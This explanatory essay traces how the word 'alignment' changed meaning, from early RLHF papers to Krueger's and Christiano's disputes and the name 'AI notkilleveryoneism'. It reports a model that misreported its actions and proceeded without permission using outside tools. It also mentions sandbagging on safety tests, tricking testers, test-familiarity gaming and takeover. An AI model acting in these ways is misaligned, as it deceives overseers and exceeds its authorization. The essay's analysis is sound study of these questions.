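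Askell and colleagues first tried a simple alignment technique, giving their models a 4,600-word prompt that contained 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. The researchers doubted that prompting would be enough, because a model might copy the manner of an honest expert without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

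Anthropic's next paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), kept the definition, which it called pragmatic, and raised a similar worry that its methods might make models aligned only "on the surface". It also used "unaligned model" for a language model without the extra training. In this sense, a base model is unaligned simply because nobody has turned it into an assistant, even if it has never deceived or harmed anyone.

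### A stage of training and a selling point

By 2026, "alignment" could refer to a stage in building a language model. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026), a survey of theories about language models, divides a model's life into data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation. It describes the alignment stage as fine-tuning behavior on human preferences, most notably through RLHF. The alignment chapter covers the control of superintelligent systems, but also studies of whether reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning. Those studies are about capability, and they appear under "alignment" because they also use reinforcement learning.

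When alignment is a stage of training, it can also be shallow or be reversed. Gan and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response, enough to start a refusal, while leaving the harmful knowledge in place. Researchers can call such a model "aligned" because it has been through that stage, but in Russell's or Christiano's sense of the word, the finding would be a reason to doubt that it was ever aligned.

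"Aligned" has also become a selling point. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method was value-aligned. They add that nobody had independently evaluated that claim. They also read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. They found these papers by following citations from four influential works, including the InstructGPT paper and Askell and colleagues' paper, so the result describes the research that grew out of RLHF better than it describes the whole field.

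The word has kept its wider meanings too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), announced a special track on AI alignment for its January 2026 conference, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell as one of the chairs. The topics included reward modeling, human oversight of capable systems, interpretability (understanding how models work), superintelligence and public participation in choosing values. They also included government regulation and protection against malicious users, both of which Christiano's definition leaves out. *Alignment*, a post about the announcement on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that the word had been gaining new meanings for decades and suggested some influence from Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which even evil characters have an "alignment". A reader who worked in tech recalled a manager using "aligned" to mean "in agreement".

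AI companies have also begun to use the word for behavior that sounds more like the early worries. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) explains alignment as "how well the model adheres to what humans would like it to do". The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff clearly counts the deception as an alignment failure, but is less clear about whether the same tests covered the overstepping.

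This is still behavioral alignment, because the tests measure what a model does. But an agent that takes actions can go wrong in ways that a chatbot answering questions can't. An agent that falsely reports its own work may be mistaken or may be hiding something, which is the distinction Christiano cared about.

### Three ideals that can conflict

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, think these uses reflect different ideals. Under "task reliability", an AI is aligned if it does what people want, and any shortfall in competence counts as misalignment. They put InstructGPT here. "Social judiciousness" asks whether an AI, in the setting where people use it, creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A recommendation system that maximizes clicks exactly as its designers intended can fail this test by making people addicted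 or polarized. "Takeover avoidance" concerns what a very capable AI optimizes for. Jha and colleagues set out what each ideal tries to align, and to what:

| Ideal | What to align | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI behavior that developers can measure locally | Developers' intentions |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems deployed in realistic settings | Some external normative standard |
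| Takeover avoidance | The optimization target of a highly capable AI | Targets that don't involve a takeover |

The entry "developers' intentions" simplifies the InstructGPT case. Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to follow users' intentions. They trained it on contractors' preferences and wrote the instructions the contractors were given.

Jha and colleagues' example of a conflict is work to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Someone worried about takeover may want specific countermeasures in place first, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world may understand its own situation better. It could then be better at evading oversight or deliberately underperforming on a safety test. Jha and colleagues don't measure the size of this effect, but list it as a question for future experiments.

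Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve more than one of the ideals, but say they have found no positive argument in the published literature that the ideals broadly complement one another. Filtering training data, for example, may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness with little loss of task reliability. They also accept that outside evaluations can be useful to everyone, but warn that an official who asks for an "alignment" audit out of concern about demographic bias could instead get a test of whether the model can copy itself, or the reverse.

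That puts the burden of proof on the people who see agreement, and the audit example doesn't quite support it. An ambiguous word can lead an official to order the wrong test, but a model can pass both tests, so the two aims needn't conflict. The hallucination example is a better case of conflict because it shows that work on one kind of alignment could set back another, though not how often this happens.

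## Complaints of dilution and the name "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Some of the people who worry most about superintelligence think the AI industry has watered down the term "alignment." MIRI's 2014 writing on alignment was about how to build a machine smarter than people without causing a disaster. Companies now call a chatbot "aligned" because it is polite and follows instructions. Someone who hears that alignment is going well may conclude that the original danger has shrunk, although nobody has shown that it has.

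David Krueger made this argument in two posts in 2026. The first, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, is mostly about "safety", and he thinks the confusion over that word does fairly little harm. A researcher had recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Five years earlier, Krueger remarks, the same person might have said the opposite. His second post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, calls "alignment" a dangerous word. He separates getting a language model to do what people want from getting it to *want* to do what they want, and describes five mistakes that the word encourages:

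1. People confuse an AI being aligned with anyone being able to tell that it is.
2. They call an AI "aligned" instead of asking how aligned it is, although no AI is perfectly aligned.
3. They confuse getting a tool to behave as intended with getting an agent to understand their values well enough that they could hand it "the keys to the kingdom".
4. They suggest that current techniques will work on superintelligence.
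5. They assume that solving the technical problem would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Krueger calls the gap between being aligned and being verifiably aligned "the assurance problem", and thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train an AI by trial and error, which he compares to giving a dog treats for doing tricks. They don't write its goals into it, and they can't easily see which goals it has learned. He writes that when a company says its model is aligned, it means that, to the company, the model seems aligned.

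Großmann collects some evidence that this gap is hard to close. A 2026 proof shows that no finite set of observations can generally certify that a system is aligned if the inputs it might receive are unlimited. This is a worst-case result, so people may still be able to check a restricted system. An experiment raises a more practical worry. Researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and the models then refused more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a good score can partly reflect familiarity with the test.

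As for the last mistake, an AI could be well aligned with a company that cares more about profit than about people, or with a small group planning a coup. Krueger thinks people who equate "solve alignment" with "make sure AI doesn't kill everyone" assume these dangers don't exist.

He also points out that all five mistakes make the situation look better than it is. But the word can mislead in the other direction too. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a user, "My rules are more important than not harming you," and people passed this around as an example of misalignment. *AI #1* (2023), the first of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly roundups, quotes the researcher John Wentworth's reply that this interpretation was probably a mistake. A language model can produce a threatening sentence without any internal plan to harm anyone, so a reader who took such sentences as signs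 of a hostile goal would think things were worse than the evidence showed.

### An argument that changes meaning halfway

The idea that current techniques will carry over to superintelligence can rest on an argument like this:

1. Training with human feedback made this chatbot aligned.
2. An aligned superintelligence would be safe.
3. So training a superintelligence with human feedback would make it safe.

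The first step uses "aligned" in the behavioral sense, which concerns only the chatbot's outputs. The second step sounds true because the reader now takes "aligned" to mean something much stronger, such as having an objective that matches human values. This is equivocation, an argument that seems to work only because a word changes meaning between its steps. Keeping to one meaning throughout makes at least one of the steps, or the link between them, much weaker:

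| Meaning of "aligned" | Is the chatbot aligned? | Would an aligned superintelligence be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Mostly, as far as tests show | Not necessarily: it might behave well only while people can check its work |
| Intent | Unclear: good answers don't settle what it is trying to do | Not necessarily: it could make a terrible mistake, or serve a bad operator |
| Value | Unclear, for the same reason | Much more likely |
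| Outcome | Perhaps, if running it has turned out well | Yes, by definition |

The outcome row comes closest to supporting both steps, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. A method that worked on a chatbot might fail on something far more capable, whatever anyone means by "aligned". Krueger gives two reasons to expect this. A smarter AI may be able to trick the people testing it. Companies also plan to have AIs build smarter AIs, so a superintelligence could work quite differently from the models researchers used to develop their techniques.

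The argument therefore also needs the premise that the method keeps working as AI becomes more capable. Someone might have good reasons to believe it.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers became much more optimistic around the start of 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, the davidad who traced the history of the word, is a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

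Garriga-Alonso's main argument is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time for this trial and error, and the two would disagree about that even if they agreed on a definition of alignment.

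Garriga-Alonso also argues that a model trained on human writing "understands human values fairly innately now". This is real progress, since in 2019 Russell and other leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, one of the leading systems of the time, had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like that. But understanding values is different from acting on them, as shown by the hospital assistant that worked for a private clinic even though it understood its manager well.

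Dalrymple comes closer to the equivocation, since he is optimistic partly because he finds current models more aligned than he anticipated. That alone would be little evidence about superintelligence. But he also has hope for scalable oversight, in which weaker AIs that people trust help them monitor stronger ones. Good behavior in current models could then matter later, because those models could do some of the monitoring. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic versions of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped.

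So neither optimist relies solely on the ambiguity of "aligned". The ambiguity is a bigger risk in remarks such as "our AI is very aligned", which leave listeners to decide what the word means.

Several people who work on these methods acknowledged their limits. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, thought safeguards could improve step by step with the models, but said researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial test would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expected many methods to start breaking down at that point. He has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Russell thought that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation, because they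 would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

Whether the problem is "nearly solved" also depends on how much risk people will accept. Dalrymple's lower figure is a sign of great progress to someone whose estimate started at 50%, but it still means a one in 20 chance of human extinction.

### "Alignment-washing" and Christiano's reply

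The complaint had come up several years before Krueger's posts. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, a forum post called *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* accused the company of "alignment-washing", something like greenwashing. The author argued that if InstructGPT can't follow simple instructions, it lacks capability rather than alignment, and that toxic or biased answers aren't misalignment either. The post said that the "goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone" and that nobody should dilute that focus. The author worried that OpenAI would stretch the word "alignment" to cover things the company was good at but that were irrelevant to this goal. When another reader said there was little evidence of such a motive, the author agreed that the accusation was very speculative.

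Paul Christiano replied under the post that "there was no time when alignment meant 'AI doesn't kill everyone.'" Russell's value alignment, MIRI's 2014 agenda and Christiano's definition all required more of AI than leaving people alive. Bostrom's control problem was also broader, covering any conflict of interest between people and the AI they built.

Christiano especially criticized the Arbital definition, by which alignment covers whatever makes running an advanced AI turn out well. He called it "absolutely terrible" because practically anything might count. He thought researchers should name the problem they want to work on, and then argue separately that it matters. If "alignment" means whatever really matters, people who disagree about what matters will argue about what the word covers. He thought the community had defined its terms badly from the start, equivocated between definitions,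 and built disputed factual claims into them, so he rejected the account in which outsiders had corrupted a clear term.

The critic conceded that "AI alignment" had never referred exclusively to existential risk. The critic still thought that LessWrong discussions of it had usually been mainly about existential risk, and that the harms Bostrom had in mind did not include gender bias. The critic then openly switched to a weaker claim, that some of what OpenAI called alignment was really capability work, such as getting GPT to "better understand and follow instructions".

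Christiano thought this example mixed two things. Teaching a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, although people who use the de re reading of "what H wants" might call it alignment. Training a model to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. Krueger's second post gives the example of a list that pairs "Strawberry" with "Fraise" and "Orange" with "Orange" and ends with "Apple", which GPT-3 would probably continue with "Pomme". GPT-3 could already translate the words, so training it to translate on request mainly changed how it used that ability. In practice, one round of training can improve both a model's understanding of instructions and its tendency to follow them, and it may be hard to tell how much each has changed.

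The critic could have insisted on Bostrom's usage, which concerned only superintelligence. Christiano accepted that this would be reasonable, but it would mean either that nobody was yet researching the control problem or that people had to settle which current work would eventually help, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

Yudkowsky comes closest to a counterexample to Christiano's history. He explained that when he called alignment difficult, he meant that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." But that was the minimum he would settle for, and his Arbital definition required good outcomes. Christiano's history is also evidence against the claim in Krueger's first post that people adopted "AI alignment" specifically for the problem of stopping a superintelligence from going rogue and killing everyone. The critics have a stronger case if they complain about which machines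 the word describes, because, as Christiano noted, MIRI had defined "aligned" only for AI smarter than people.

### Where "AI notkilleveryoneism" came from

Yudkowsky responded to the drift in meaning with "AI notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately blunt name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He seems to have been unhappy with both older names, but people had different complaints about each.

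Some writers complained that "AI safety" had come to cover other subjects. Yudkowsky reportedly said that it now meant short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund, which he associated with the academic left. A reader objected that people usually call those topics "AI ethics". Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *AI #1*, writing that people who said "AI safety" usually meant stopping an AI from saying anything racist. He considered racist AI a "very real" problem, but thought it was "hijacking" the term.

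According to Krueger, the people worried about extinction were partly responsible for this dilution. Around 2015, they adopted the term "AI safety" partly to make their concern more respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. Critics on the other side object that using "safety" only for extinction implies that discrimination by an AI is not a safety matter for the people it harms.

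Yudkowsky's original post proposing the new name has proved hard to trace, so its exact date and his explanation of the name are uncertain. A dictionary entry based on Wiktionary, legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, says he coined it in 2023. But Christiano was already calling it a "recent amusing proposal" in his reply to the critic of OpenAI, whose post appears to date from January 2023, so Yudkowsky could have proposed it in the first weeks of that year or late in 2022.

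Others soon picked up the name. In February 2023 Mowshowitz was writing about "AI Don't-Kill-Everyoneism", which he defined as wanting AI neither to kill all people nor to wipe out all value in the universe. In March Nate Soares of MIRI published *Deep Deceptiveness*, which opens with a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". Soares evidently thought that readers still needed the old word. By May the name was the title of a short blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), which welcomed the fact that people could finally discuss the danger but said it still felt weird to say that the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans".

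### Does the name fit?

The new name does prevent the equivocation. If someone says a chatbot has not killed everyone, nobody will take this as evidence that the same training would make a superintelligence safe. A company also has little reason to advertise its chatbot this way.

The blogger nostalgebraist thought the name was misleading in a different way. It sounds like an ordinary wish not to die, but everyone will die eventually, "AI or no AI". On this view, the people using the name really care about who controls the distant future. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered in *Response to nostalgebraist* that they fear a future run by AI would be bad and also don't want AIs to murder them or their children. He saw nothing wrong with leading with the reason that most people find more intuitive. That defense is fair as long as the speaker holds both concerns and expects the deaths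 that the name describes.

A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned that expectation, putting the chance that literally everyone would die after an AI takeover below 50%, but saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would. The commenter reasoned that an AI might care about people very slightly, or have reasons to strike a deal that keeps them alive, and that doing so might take few resources. The commenter compared the name to calling opposition to Vladimir Putin "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism", since someone could have good reasons to oppose Putin gaining more power without expecting him to kill every American.

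Byrnes said he didn't use the name "AI notkilleveryoneism" himself, but accepted that he should check whether he thought extinction was less likely than takeover. For someone who cares mainly about whether people survive, an AI takeover that left most people alive and comfortable would be a much smaller disaster than the name suggests.

The name "AI notkilleveryoneism" has not replaced the old ones. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile 2025 essay in Palladium, says the name failed to catch on among the people it was supposed to describe. The essay calls them "AI Doomers" because they agree on no name. It also says that they moved from "AI safety" to "AI alignment" after others had taken over the first name. That may describe part of the community, but it doesn't fit MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, which adopted "alignment" in 2014 in place of "Friendly AI". MIRI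 still uses the word. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, it called for a halt to AI development until "the alignment problem has been solved".

Christiano preferred "AI existential safety" for work on reducing existential risk, and Krueger uses it too. The term covers a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless, so it avoids the objection about survivors. It also excludes the safety of self-driving cars. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, who directed research alongside him at the British government's AI safety institute, accepted "AI safety" as a label for his own work but not "AI existential safety". The drawback is that "existential" needs explaining, unlike "kill everyone".

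Christiano liked Yudkowsky's name too, but for a narrower area within existential safety, that of reducing the risk that an AI *deliberately* kills everyone. That definition would leave out a disaster in which companies gradually hand control to AIs that serve profit, without any AI intending to kill anyone.
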